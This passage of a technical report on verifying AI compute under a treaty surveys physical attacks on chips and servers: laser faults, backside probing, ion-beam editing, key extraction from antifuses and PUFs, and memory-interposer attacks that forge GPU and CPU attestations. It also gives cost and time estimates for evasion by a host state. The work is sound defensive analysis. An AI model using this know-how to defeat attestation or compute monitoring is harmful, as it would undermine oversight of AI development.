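More recent sensors respond to lasers. Alioto, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Laser Voltage Probing Attack Detection via Leakage Shift Monitoring Without Dedicated Sensors*, tested a 28 nm chip that detects optical probing through changes in leakage current. The detection circuit increased the chip's area by 4.35%, and its readings under attack differed from normal ones by more than six standard deviations. These results are for a chip that is switched on, whereas Viera, Backert and Dutertre, in *Power-Off Laser Attack Against Bulk Built-in Current Sensors*, investigated whether a laser could permanently shift the alarm threshold of a different type of sensor while the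 power is off.

Designers can also scramble the bus by reordering its wires or encrypting its data. Most of the scrambling that Kömmerling and Kuhn encountered was a simple reordering visible under a microscope. Encryption is stronger, but the data must still be readable wherever the processor uses them.

Random timing makes faults harder to aim. Kömmerling and Kuhn proposed a chip that skips external clock cycles at random and executes about a quarter of them. After *c* external cycles, the probability that the chip has executed exactly *n* is approximately

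√(8/π*c*) · exp(−8(*n* − *c*/4)²/*c*).

After 1,000 cycles, the most likely count is 250, with a probability of only 5%. An attacker aiming at one instruction at that point would miss at least 19 times in 20. This gives little protection against a laboratory that can make hundreds of attempts. But if the attacker has to hit three independent checks in the same run, the chance of success falls to about one in 8,000.

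A chip with redundant logic similarly performs a calculation in two or more separate circuits and stops if the answers differ. Each copy takes up chip area and uses power, and an attacker with several laser beams may be able to cause the same error in all of them.

Layered defences can limit the damage when one of them fails. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes an attack on a chip made to store secrets. The Ledger laboratory used a laser to bypass the signature check and run its own firmware, but it found the chip's hardware-protected storage remarkably resilient. Under a treaty, the key would be safe, but a host state could run firmware that misreports what the chip has computed, if that firmware could still get its reports signed.

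### Through the back

In a conventional chip, the transistors lie at the surface of the silicon and the wiring sits on top of them. An active shield is the top layer of that wiring, so it protects only the front. An attacker working from the back goes through plain silicon to reach the transistors.

The back of a high-performance chip is easy to reach because manufacturers mount the die face down, in a flip-chip package, with its back against the heat sink. *BackMon*, which proposes a tamper detector for this surface, notes that many optical attacks now require only detaching the heat sink. Attacks with needles or electron beams still require removing silicon.

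The possibility of reaching a chip's circuits from the rear was public long before researchers showed what it meant for security. Anderson and Kuhn mention an infrared technique from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that could read the logic states of individual transistors from that side. In 1999, Kömmerling and Kuhn described polishing a chip down to a few tens of micrometres and cutting through the remaining silicon with an ion beam. They doubted that pirates had done this yet, but told designers to prepare for it.

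In *Breaking and entering through the silicon* (2013), Helfmeier, Nedospasov and colleagues used needles to probe the die from the back. *BackMon* classes their microprobing as fully invasive. In a talk that year, *Security of the IC Backside*, Nedospasov explained that chipmakers had buried sensitive signals under so many metal layers that the back had become the more attractive route. From there, an attacker could probe single transistors or reset fuses, the one-time switches that hold a chip's security settings. He thought manufacturers could do little to prevent this.

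Optical attacks then removed the need for cutting. In *No Place to Hide*, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues probed secret data on a 60 nm FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer can configure. They targeted their own demonstration circuit, so it remained unclear whether the method would work on a commercial design the attackers did not already know.

In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017) describe an optical attack on a Xilinx Kintex-7, a 28 nm FPGA that decrypts its configuration file internally. They read out the decrypted data without polishing or otherwise preparing the silicon. They estimate that an attacker would need less than ten working days for the optical analysis and for reverse-engineering the relevant circuits. Their optical resolution was about 1 µm, roughly 35 times the nominal feature size. The small transistors did not protect the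 chip, because an attacker needs to distinguish useful signals from one another but does not need to see each transistor.

Accelerators would still be harder targets because their transistors are much smaller and their circuits far more complex. ASM International, an engineering society that covers failure analysis, notes that lower operating voltages also shift the emitted light to longer wavelengths, which blurs the image and weakens photon-emission methods in particular. The attacker also has to remove the heat sink to see the silicon, and the chip cannot run at full load without cooling. It does not need full load to sign a message, though, so the need for cooling protects the accelerator's main computation better than its keys.

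### Power wiring as an accidental shield

Chipmakers have begun to move the wires that supply power from the front of the die to the back, to save space and reduce voltage losses. This puts dense metal over the surface that optical attacks use. *Die-Level Defect Localization of Super Power Rail Using Dynamic Lock-In Thermography* covers TSMC's A16 process, one of the first with this design, and reports that laser stimulation and photon emission "are no longer viable" there. Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) says the change fundamentally disrupts established testing methods.

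Even when light is blocked, an attacker can still reach the transistors by opening a path with an ion beam. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells failure-analysis equipment, writes that backside access to the transistors becomes effectively impossible without ion-beam preparation. The attack becomes slower, more expensive and more likely to damage the chip, because the attacker has to cut through wires that supply its power.

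Manufacturers also have to find faults in these chips, so they are developing replacements for the optical methods. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) presents a way to locate failures on a 2 nm chip by the heat they give off, and a new way to strip the backside metal. *Failure Analysis of a 2nm device with BSPDN Architecture*, a 2025 conference poster by Ke, Tsai and Lin, describes how TSMC and Thermo Fisher engineers applied electron beams to an A16 device. Senger, Posada and colleagues at Intel covered the same transition in a 2025 talk, *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery*.

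Heat imaging is probably less of a concern for a treaty designer than electron beams. Heat spreads through the chip before a camera detects it, so the image may be good enough to find a defect, but reading a key bit by bit is much harder. An electron beam, like optical probing, can record a signal at a particular point.

The industry's other response could create a different weakness. William Lo of Nvidia told failure analysts in November 2025 that the field was shifting towards "test and diagnostics", according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (2026). This means designing chips from the start with features that make them easier to test and probe. If an attacker reactivated an accelerator's test port, the chip would not be well protected even if its power wiring were opaque. Attackers have long used such features.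 Smartcard makers used to disable test circuits by blowing a fuse, but Kömmerling and Kuhn report that attackers reconnected the circuits and used them to copy the entire memory. More recently, *Shoot on (Core)Sight* describes using a laser to re-enable secure debugging on the RP2350 microcontroller.

This protection comes too late for much of the hardware a treaty would cover. Nvidia's H100, for example, which TSMC makes on its 4N process, has no power wiring on its back.

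### Thousands of security blocks

Designers can try to defend against circuit editing by making any single edit useless. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering up to 10,000 small security blocks across the accelerator's die. Each block would control a simple but necessary operation, such as routing data left or right, and would stop performing it when its authorisation ran out.

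To renew the authorisation, the block generates a random number, and an outside authority returns a licence signed for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance, which falls with each operation and resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use less than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

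An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Suppose this requires 5,000 edits per chip and each edit leaves the chip working with probability *q*, so the chip survives them all with probability *q*^5,000. If 99.9% of edits are harmless, fewer than 1% of chips survive. Half would survive if the success rate were 99.986% per edit. At an hour per edit, one machine would take about 5,700 years to modify 10,000 chips. Full automation at one minute per edit would reduce this to 95 years, or one year with 95 machines.

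Petrie adds that the features of chips below 7 nm are smaller than most common ion-beam tools can resolve. Jonathan Happel of the enclosure company TamperSec disputes that kind of argument. In an online discussion of on-chip verification, he said that gallium beams can make edits down to about 7 nm and that helium beams, at three to five times the cost, reach 1 to 2 nm. He would attack from the back, where the transistors are accessible without cutting through the wiring. Happel has a commercial interest in the answer, since his company sells the alternative to relying on the die alone.

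On beam width alone, Happel has the better case. Process names such as "7 nm" are labels and do not measure any part of the chip. Even in TSMC's 3 nm generation, which is newer than the H100's, the closest wires are about 24 nm apart, center to center. Kömmerling and Kuhn reported gallium beams 5 to 10 nm wide in 1999, so the beam is narrower than that spacing.

But beam width is a poor guide to what an operator can edit, because the ions scatter and damage material around the cut, and the hole has to pass through everything above the target. Kömmerling and Kuhn gave a hole's maximum depth as 12 times its width, so a hole through 30 µm of silicon would be at least 2.5 µm wide. On an H100, which has about 100 transistors per square micrometre, that hole would expose more than 600 transistors. The attacker would have to thin the silicon much further around each target. Petrie cites a failure-analysis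 paper on the limits of ion beams at the 14 nm node, which suggests that editing had become difficult well before chips reached 7 nm.

Petrie's stated reason is weak, but he is probably right that advanced chips are difficult to edit. The number of blocks contributes more to the defence than the size of their transistors. Happel called editing an H100's logic the most advanced invasive attack he could think of. He thought it would be simpler to read out the authentication key or replace the separate root-of-trust chip on the circuit board. He also expected power wiring on the back of the chip to make his preferred approach harder.

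Redundancy protects only against attacks an attacker must repeat for each block. Anderson and Kuhn describe a smartcard whose random number generator produced almost all ones when the supply voltage dropped slightly. If one voltage change had the same effect on every block, they might all request the same number again and accept an old licence. Petrie anticipates biased generators and proposes combining several sources of randomness. He would also include blocks that use counters, different cryptography or no cryptography. These variations matter as much as the number of blocks, because 10,000 copies of one design would share its flaws.

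Ansari regards redundancy as the design's strength and the physical exposure of each block as its weakness, since no single tamper-proof boundary surrounds the blocks. Petrie lists secure enclosures among his countermeasures, so the two approaches can work together. The main adversary he considers is a secret non-state project with a budget of $1 billion, and he treats a state as the more ambitious case.

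The design also solves only part of a treaty's problem. Its main version stores no secrets on the chip, because checking a licence requires only a public key, whereas reporting on past use requires a private key. Petrie suggests that the blocks could keep an audit log and attest to it, but that would give attackers a secret to extract.

### From one chip to thousands

The published attacks were on smartcards, microcontrollers and FPGAs. They show that a method can work, and Tajik and colleagues also show that it can work quickly on a commercial product. None of this work shows how many accelerators an attacker would ruin, or whether the rest would keep working.

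An edited accelerator would face conditions that a laboratory sample does not. To reach its transistors from the back, an attacker has to thin the surface through which the chip loses heat. An edit that lasts an afternoon is enough to read a key. To train a model secretly, however, the attacker would have to reattach the cooling plate, and the thinned die would have to withstand hundreds of watts and repeated heating for months.

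If editing destroys half of the chips, a state that wants 5,000 altered accelerators has to explain the loss of another 5,000, while a state that needs only five could hide its losses among ordinary failures. Published laboratory results therefore cast much more doubt on protecting a few critical devices than on protecting a whole data centre.

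## Stored keys and physically unclonable functions under invasive attack

An attacker who copies an accelerator's private key can sign attestations in the accelerator's name on any computer, without editing its circuits. Petrie and Aarne therefore want a guarantee processor's stored data to stay secret even from an adversary with scanning equipment.

### Where a chip can keep a key

The cheapest permanent memory is fixed at manufacture and identical in every copy, so it cannot give each chip its own key, but fuses can be set differently in each chip. A fuse is a small conducting link that a laser or a strong current breaks to record a bit, and the break leaves a mark. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) note in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* that an optical microscope can read laser-cut fuses in a chip's top metal layer. Newer fuses lie deeper,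 and reading them requires removing the layers above and using an electron microscope.

Flash memory stores a bit as trapped charge, which researchers have read with an electron microscope on chips with 350 nm features. Adding flash to a 90 nm process takes eleven extra masks (the stencils used to print circuits), so many processors keep their flash on a separate chip that an attacker can easily copy.

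Battery-backed memory is ordinary working memory (SRAM) that a battery keeps powered. Its advantage is that the chip can erase it when it detects an attack. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018), Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues read a 256-bit key from the battery-backed memory of a 20 nm Xilinx FPGA. They scanned the back of the die with a laser that warmed one spot at a time, and recorded small changes in the battery current that depended on whether each cell held a 0 or a 1. One scan captured the key, and working out where and how the chip stored it took less than seven hours. The chip's own defences could not react because everything except the key memory was switched off. An enclosure with its own power supply could still have reacted, so the result is stronger evidence against the chip's erasure circuit than against the enclosure's.

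### Reading antifuses with an ion beam

Antifuses had the best reputation of these memories. The only trace of a stored bit is damage to an insulating layer about a nanometre thick. Synopsys, which licenses the antifuse design in Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller, claimed that the contents were "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack. Cutting out and imaging each cell takes about a day and costs about $3,000 per bit, so reading a 256-bit key that way would cost more than half a million dollars.

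Zonenberg and colleagues at the security company IOActive found a way to read thousands of cells at once. A scanning ion beam leaves positive charge on whatever it hits. The charge drains away through the closed antifuse of a programmed cell but builds up in an unprogrammed one, making its contact look darker. Failure analysts already used this effect, called passive voltage contrast, to find defects. On the RP2350, a 40 nm chip, the team extracted 2,048 bits of data in about an hour, not counting initial sample preparation.

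*RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), a report for IOActive, estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method on spare chips, then one to two days for each target. One university laboratory rents out its ion beam for about $200 an hour. The attack destroys the chip, because it removes the wiring above the memory.

Each contact serves two cells and looks bright in the image if either is programmed, so an attacker who images rows containing 1010 and 0011 sees 1011. If the second row is blank, which Zonenberg and colleagues expect to be common in real RP2350 products, the attacker can read the complete key. If both rows hold random data, the attacker can be sure of both bits only where both are zero, which is about a quarter of the positions. Filling the second row with the opposite of each key bit makes every position look programmed. The team recommends this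 as a stopgap but thinks attackers could probably learn to read the rows separately.

Preparing the sample can also go wrong. One early test used a different ion technique, which set every antifuse in the array to 1. The IOActive report therefore predicts that a real attacker would buy several samples. Extra samples help if a company has put the same firmware key in all its products, but each treaty chip should have its own key. A host state could practise on spare accelerators but would still get only one attempt at each declared accelerator's key.

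Other researchers got past the RP2350's protections without reading the antifuses directly. *Security through Transparency* describes five attacks that used voltage, electromagnetic or laser faults. Raspberry Pi has since strengthened the chip's boot code against faults and fixed a vulnerability to power disruption, according to *Shoot on (Core)Sight*. The stronger boot code does not protect against direct reading of the antifuses, because the chip does not boot again once that attack is under way.

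Zonenberg and colleagues argue that the underlying physics applies to antifuses from many manufacturers and process generations. That is plausible, but they tested only one memory design on one process.

### How an SRAM PUF makes a key

A PUF avoids storing the key. The envelopes described earlier derive a key from a barrier around the device, whereas an SRAM PUF derives one from the chip's memory cells.

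Each cell contains two inverters, small circuits that keep each other's output steady once the cell has settled at 0 or 1. The design makes them identical, but manufacturing leaves one slightly stronger, and that imbalance decides which way the cell settles when the power comes on. Most cells settle the same way every time, and the pattern across thousands of cells is different on every chip. *Public-Key Based Authentication Architecture for IoT Devices Using PUF* (2020) points out that even someone with the design files cannot predict the pattern, because the files do not contain the imbalances.

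In some SRAM cells the inverters are so evenly matched that electrical noise decides whether the cell powers up as 0 or 1. The survey *Physical Unclonable Functions (PUF) for IoT Devices* (2022) lists one SRAM PUF with a reliability of 88%. About one bit in eight may therefore differ from the original reading, and even one wrong bit makes a cryptographic key useless.

To correct the errors, the manufacturer chooses a random key, assigns several cells to each key bit, and records where the power-up pattern differs from the repeated key. This record is the helper data. It can sit in ordinary, readable memory. At every later start, the chip combines the helper data with its new, noisy pattern and takes a majority vote for each key bit. Here is an invented example with the three-bit key 101 and five cells per bit:

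| Step | First key bit | Second key bit | Third key bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key bit repeated five times | 11111 | 00000 | 11111 |
| Power-up pattern at the factory | 10110 | 01101 | 00101 |
| Helper data (1 where the two rows above differ) | 01001 | 01101 | 11010 |
| Noisy pattern at a later start | 11110 | 11111 | 00101 |
| Comparison (1 where the noisy pattern and helper data differ) | 10111 | 10010 | 11111 |
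| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the 15 cells settled the wrong way, and the chip still recovered 101. An attacker who reads the helper data for the first bit can tell that the factory pattern was either 10110 or its opposite, 01001, but not which. This secrecy depends on the cells being equally likely to start at 0 or 1.

Five cells per bit would be too few in practice. If 12% of cells gave the wrong value, a 128-bit key would be wrong about 84% of the time. Fifteen cells per bit would reduce this to about 1.6%. Real products use more efficient codes. The correction step also gives attackers another target. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* points to attacks that inject faults into this step or measure its power use or emissions.

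An SRAM PUF has only one power-up pattern, so it yields one key or a few, and specialists call it a "weak" PUF. A "strong" PUF accepts a vast number of inputs, called challenges, and gives a device-specific response to each. An inspecting party could record some of these pairs before delivery and use each pair once to check the chip's identity. "Strong" refers to the number of challenges, not to how well the circuit resists attack.

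### Reading and copying an SRAM PUF

In 2013, a group at the Technical University of Berlin published two attacks on SRAM PUFs. In *Invasive PUF Analysis*, Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013) scanned memory from the back of the die with a heating laser. A single scan covered about 4,000 bits on a 600 nm microcontroller and about 7,200 on a 300 nm one, both running demonstration PUFs. The chip had to be at least partly powered, with its clock stopped, and drawing a low, steady current. The group also halted an Infineon security chip by lowering its supply voltage to 0.7 volts.

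Two members of the group, Christian Boit and Jean-Pierre Seifert, later joined the 2018 study of battery-backed memory. In that study, Lohrke and colleagues wrote that the 2013 experiments showed that the image changed with the data, but did not extract any data. Their own recovery of a complete key, from a chip made on a much smaller process, makes the threat to SRAM PUFs more credible. They believe that any chip with SRAM is exposed in principle, but they did not test a PUF.

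In the other attack, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) made a physical copy. They first recorded a chip's power-up pattern from the faint light its transistors emitted, according to *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018). Then they used a focused ion beam on the back of a second chip to disconnect selected transistors, which forced its cells to settle the same way as the original's. The copy gave an identical response, and its memory still worked. This was again a demonstration PUF, running on an inexpensive microcontroller, the ATmega328P.

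An accelerator would be harder to read this way. At the H100's average transistor density, a laser spot 1 µm wide would cover at least a dozen six-transistor cells, so an attacker would have to separate the cells' signals or use a finer instrument, such as an electron beam. The key extraction at 20 nm is a reason not to assume that small cells are safe, but it doesn't show how much more work they would take to read.

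### Measuring a strong PUF

Strong PUFs have too many responses to read out, which might make them safer. *New Family of Stream Ciphers as Physically Clone-Resistant VLSI-Structures* (2019) describes them as less susceptible to invasive attacks, but warns that attackers can imitate them with mathematical models.

The standard example is the arbiter PUF. A signal runs down two matching paths, and a circuit at the end, the arbiter, reports which copy arrived first. Each challenge bit changes the route or delay in one stage. A PUF with 64 stages has 2^64 possible challenges, but the delays simply add up. If *c*ᵢ is the *i*th challenge bit, the difference in arrival times is

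Δ = *d*₀ + *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*d*ₙ,

and the sign of Δ decides the response. An attacker who knows the *n* + 1 values of *d* can predict nearly all the responses. Machine learning can estimate them from the PUF's answers. For a 64-stage PUF, 2,555 challenge–response pairs were enough to predict 99% of responses.

In 2014, Tajik, Dietz and colleagues measured the delays directly (*Physical Characterization of Arbiter PUFs*). They timed, to within about 6 picoseconds, the light that transistors at the end of each path emitted when the signal arrived. Their equipment cost about €30,000. Each challenge took 12.5 seconds because the chip had to repeat it 50 million times to produce enough light. For one challenge they had not yet measured, their model predicted a delay difference of 195 picoseconds, and they then measured 199.

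They calculate that an attack on a 64-stage PUF would need only 65 challenges. At the same speed, this would take less than half an hour, even if the attacker measured the two paths separately. The attacker would not need to see the responses, and if the chip hid the challenge bits, could read them from the pattern of light.

The experiment was much smaller than that. It used eight stages on a 180 nm programmable chip and had no arbiter, because the team could not make the wiring to one symmetrical enough. The figures for longer PUFs are extrapolations, but the measurements show that a huge number of challenges gives little protection if a few dozen delays determine all the responses.

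### Whether probing disturbs the secret

PUF vendors reasonably reply that the secret lies in tiny physical differences, so an attacker who thins or cuts the chip should change those differences and lose the key.

In a 2014 review, *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues answered this with results from their own cloning work. They had removed as much as 99% of a chip's thickness without changing its SRAM PUF's response. They also saw a conflict between two things manufacturers want from a PUF, reliability and sensitivity to tampering. A product must generate the same key in heat, in cold and after years of use, and a circuit that tolerates all this will probably tolerate some tampering too. Error correction adds to that tolerance, as it does in the PUF envelopes.

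The reply is stronger for other kinds of PUF. Tajik and colleagues acknowledge that thinning can destroy an arbiter PUF. But their timing detector worked through unthinned silicon, so they would thin only one sample, to find where to measure. Helfmeier and colleagues regard coating PUFs, which derive the secret from a protective layer over the chip, as an exception because removing the coating changes the secret.

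### The key in use

An SRAM PUF has an advantage over every kind of stored key when the power is off. It then contains no readable bits, only slight differences between transistors. According to the 2024 paper *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, current techniques could not measure those differences well enough to predict a switched-off PUF's behaviour. The method used to read the RP2350's antifuses would not reveal comparable data in an SRAM PUF.

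But to sign an attestation, the chip has to regenerate the key and move it through registers and wires. Helfmeier and colleagues note that an attacker with needles can read it there, or ignore the PUF and take the decrypted data. They conclude that a PUF adds only a layer of obfuscation against such an attacker. Signing can also leak information outside the chip, which the next section covers for server processors. On a smaller scale, *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) reports a successful attack on an off-the-shelf board by measuring the chip's supply voltage.

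Zonenberg and colleagues advise designers to avoid storing valuable, long-lived secrets in chips. Attestation makes this advice hard to follow, because the inspecting party needs each accelerator to keep a lasting identity.

### What "unclonable" has been shown to mean

A manufacturer cannot deliberately produce a second chip with the same random variations, and none of these experiments did so. Helfmeier and colleagues made a working copy by overriding the second chip's variations with an ion beam. "Unclonable" fairly describes the manufacturing process, but the experiments contradict the stronger claim that nobody can learn or reproduce a PUF's response.

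A party cheating on a treaty would not need a physical copy, because the inspecting party sees only signatures. Anyone who has the power-up pattern and the public helper data can calculate the signing key on a laptop.

An on-die PUF also regenerates its key for anyone who supplies power. If an enclosure had no battery, the host state could cut the power, remove the accelerator and restart it on a laboratory bench, where the PUF would produce the same key. The inspecting party would want the key to depend on the enclosure as well as the die, so that the accelerator could not sign anything once removed.

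## Physical attacks on today's data-centre processors

Today's accelerators run in ordinary servers, which technicians routinely open for repairs. Chipmakers protect the data inside mainly from the server's own software, using a set of features called confidential computing.

Confidential computing lets a customer use a rented server without trusting the operator's software. The customer's workload runs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The processor isolates the virtual machine from everything else on the server and encrypts its memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection to its GPUs, the accelerators it sells for AI. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its links to the processor and to other GPUs.

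The processor then signs an attestation, which is a report on the software in the virtual machine. The GPU signs one on its own configuration with a private key that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. A verification service compares the reports with reference values, and the customer sends in secrets only if they match. This check typically happens once, at startup, whereas a treaty would need reports for as long as the accelerator ran.

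The server's main memory is outside the processor, on modules plugged into the circuit board. In autumn 2025, two research groups showed that an attacker with access to those modules could defeat the protection cheaply.

### Three attacks on server memory

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The data passing through it are encrypted, but current server processors encrypt deterministically, so the ciphertext *C* depends only on the key *K*, the address and the data:

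*C* = *E*ₖ(address, data).

If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. An attacker who has learned which ciphertext stands for which value can recognise it later without breaking the cipher. Intel's older system for personal computers also mixed in something that changed with every write, for example a counter:

*C* = *E*ₖ(address, counter, data).

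Intel's older system made repeated values look different each time. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies deterministic encryption as a major cause of the attacks, and reports that Intel discontinued the older system partly because of its performance.

In the first attack, WireTap, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University recorded encrypted traffic and built a dictionary of ciphertexts. The attack worked on Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors, which use the older DDR4 memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review on a forum for Ethereum researchers, lists the equipment cost as under $1,000 and the time as under 45 minutes. The team obtained a signing key for SGX, an Intel system that isolates individual programs. With the key, the team could forge reports that passed checks by Intel's verification software, and it used one to obtain a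 secret from a blockchain's test network.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed a more active attack, Battering RAM. Their interposer makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through another address. Intel says this gives arbitrary read and write access to memory that SGX protects, again on third-generation Xeons. According to KU Leuven, the interposer costs less than €50 and the attack needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes for a 2024 attack by the same team, but these did not remove the underlying hardware weakness.

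The third attack, TEE.fail (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. The team built its equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000. The team attacked fifth-generation Xeons and AMD's Zen 5 server processors, and Intel (2025) also lists its fourth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected. The equipment could observe only one memory channel, so the attackers needed control of the operating system, as well as access to the memory slots, to direct the relevant data to that channel.

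On the Intel machine, the team extracted the key that certifies the processor's other attestation keys. The team could then sign reports for virtual machines that had no protection. The processor was fully updated and Intel's system still rated it fully trusted, so an inspecting party that checked this status would not have detected the attack. On the AMD machine, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD's feature for hiding encrypted memory from the server's software did not hide the traffic on the bus.

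### Borrowing a GPU's attestation

Chuang and colleagues found that they could present a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU.

Nvidia's signature shows that a real GPU somewhere is in confidential mode, but not that the GPU is connected to the virtual machine presenting the report. Normally, software in the virtual machine makes that connection, and the processor's attestation shows that the software is unaltered. Once the team could forge that attestation, nothing tied the GPU's report to a particular machine. The team then ran unprotected GPU workloads while passing Nvidia's check.

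A host state could use the same method to have some accelerators respond to the inspectors' checks while others ran forbidden workloads. The inspecting party could require a report from every declared accelerator by serial number. That would stop one accelerator from standing in for many but would not prove which workload each had run.

Binding an attestation to a machine is difficult even without an interposer. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways to tie an attestation to the network connection that uses it. None prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes attesting to the properties of AI models on Intel processors and H100s, excludes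 both memory interposers and physical swapping of GPUs from its scope. A treaty that relied on such a scheme would need another defence against both.

Most proposed protections for accelerators depend on the processor in a similar way. In a survey for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Wang, Huang and colleagues reviewed 51 designs. Like the earlier survey of fault attacks, theirs is titled *SoK*, short for "systematisation of knowledge". They found that 42 of the designs rely on the processor's protections. Many do not encrypt memory, so they cannot resist physical attacks, and most lack features needed to ensure that attestations are correct. Only four of the designs, including the H100's, come from industry, so these counts describe the research field better than the products on sale. They still suggest that a treaty designer could not simply replace Nvidia's system with a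 stronger one from the literature.

### What the vendors exclude

Intel declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM, pointing to a 2021 publication which states that this memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no integrity or replay protection, against physical attackers. It took the same position on TEE.fail. Intel does recommend an integrity-checking mode on newer Xeons against address tricks like Battering RAM's, but that mode only checks whether someone has altered the data, so it would not stop an interposer that only reads memory traffic. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because its system does not cover physical attacks.

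Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, disagrees about the scope and argues that physical access is exactly what these systems should protect against. Many customers evidently agreed, since Chuang and colleagues found blockchain services that used confidential computing specifically to avoid trusting the server's operator. Schneier has a point about how the industry presents its products, but Intel had stated the limit four years before the attacks.

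No mesh, sensor or seal stood between the researchers and the memory slots, so the attacks show that a protection is missing, not that a tamper-resistant design failed. The $1,000 is the cost of attacking a server that has no enclosure or whose enclosure has already failed. If a treaty required an enclosure, defeating it would be a separate cost.

The attacks also mean that enclosing the accelerator alone would not be enough, because the processor and its memory would remain exposed, and the processor's attestation is half of the evidence. The designers would have to enclose the whole server or have the treaty's reports signed with a key that the server's processor never handles. The guarantee processor in the flexHEG design would provide such a key.

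### What a host state could do

These attacks require access to the hardware and the operating system. Without an enclosure, a host state already has that access, and it can schedule an attack as maintenance.

Suppose the state's data centre has 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers of eight, and extracting a server's key takes an hour, including opening and closing the case. Ten technicians with roughly $10,000 of equipment could extract every key in about three working weeks. But if the inspecting party accepts an attestation from any genuine Intel machine, a single extracted key could sign reports for the entire data centre, which would make this a reusable break. The inspecting party could prevent that by recording every declared server's certificate before the treaty took effect. The state would then have to extract each key separately, which is only a modest obstacle at an hour per server.

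Later inspectors would probably find no trace of the attack, because the technicians could remove the interposer after extracting the key, and copying a key does not alter the processor. In the sampling example at the start of this report, the probability *d* of recognising a tampered device would be close to zero, so inspecting more servers would hardly help.

Forged attestations would also undermine the cheapest way of measuring computation. H100s contain counters that record their arithmetic operations, and the parties to a treaty could adapt them without waiting for a new chip. Ansari considers this the weakest of three metering designs against an adversary, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. If the host state can forge attestations, the inspecting party cannot rely on them to confirm that the software reporting the counts is genuine.

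### Fixes and new attacks in 2026

The vendors do repair flaws within their threat models. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack on AMD processors that used malicious boot firmware and required no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time and could forge attestations. AMD had always classed that firmware as untrusted, so it acknowledged the vulnerability and released updates for three generations of processors.

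The memory attacks are harder to fix because the encryption engine is part of the hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the engine in current processors with a microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions). Chuang and colleagues expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. A redesign would have to protect far more memory than Intel's older system, which supported 512 MB. The server version was meant to reach 1 TB, about 2,000 times as much.

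*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented a compact DDR5 interposer that takes minutes to install. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic, and they were easier to notice because they needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down. The DDRop interposer runs at full speed and blocks selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if they were current.

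Encryption does not prevent an attacker from replaying old data, because the old data still decrypt correctly. The processor would need a way to check that it is reading the latest version, and neither Intel's nor AMD's server systems provide one. De Meulemeester and colleagues interfered with protected virtual machines on both companies' platforms. On Intel's platform, they also switched a virtual machine into debug mode and forged its attestation.

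Customers have begun to address the problem by checking where a server is. Chuang and colleagues describe services that verify that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or that accept only listed processors in known locations. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation responsible for a machine should endorse it. Both approaches make sense for a company that already trusts a large cloud provider to guard its buildings. Under a treaty, the organisation responsible for the machine would be the host state or answer to it, so its endorsement would add no independent evidence. Location checks would help if inspectors controlled physical access to the servers, as they might in the guarded facility that MIRI outlined.

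### Nvidia's rack-wide encryption

Nvidia's latest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing to a whole rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain that covers 72 GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the connections between them. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus. Nvidia also offers a "Confidential Bare-Metal" configuration, in which an AI company operates and verifies dedicated machines while the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary.

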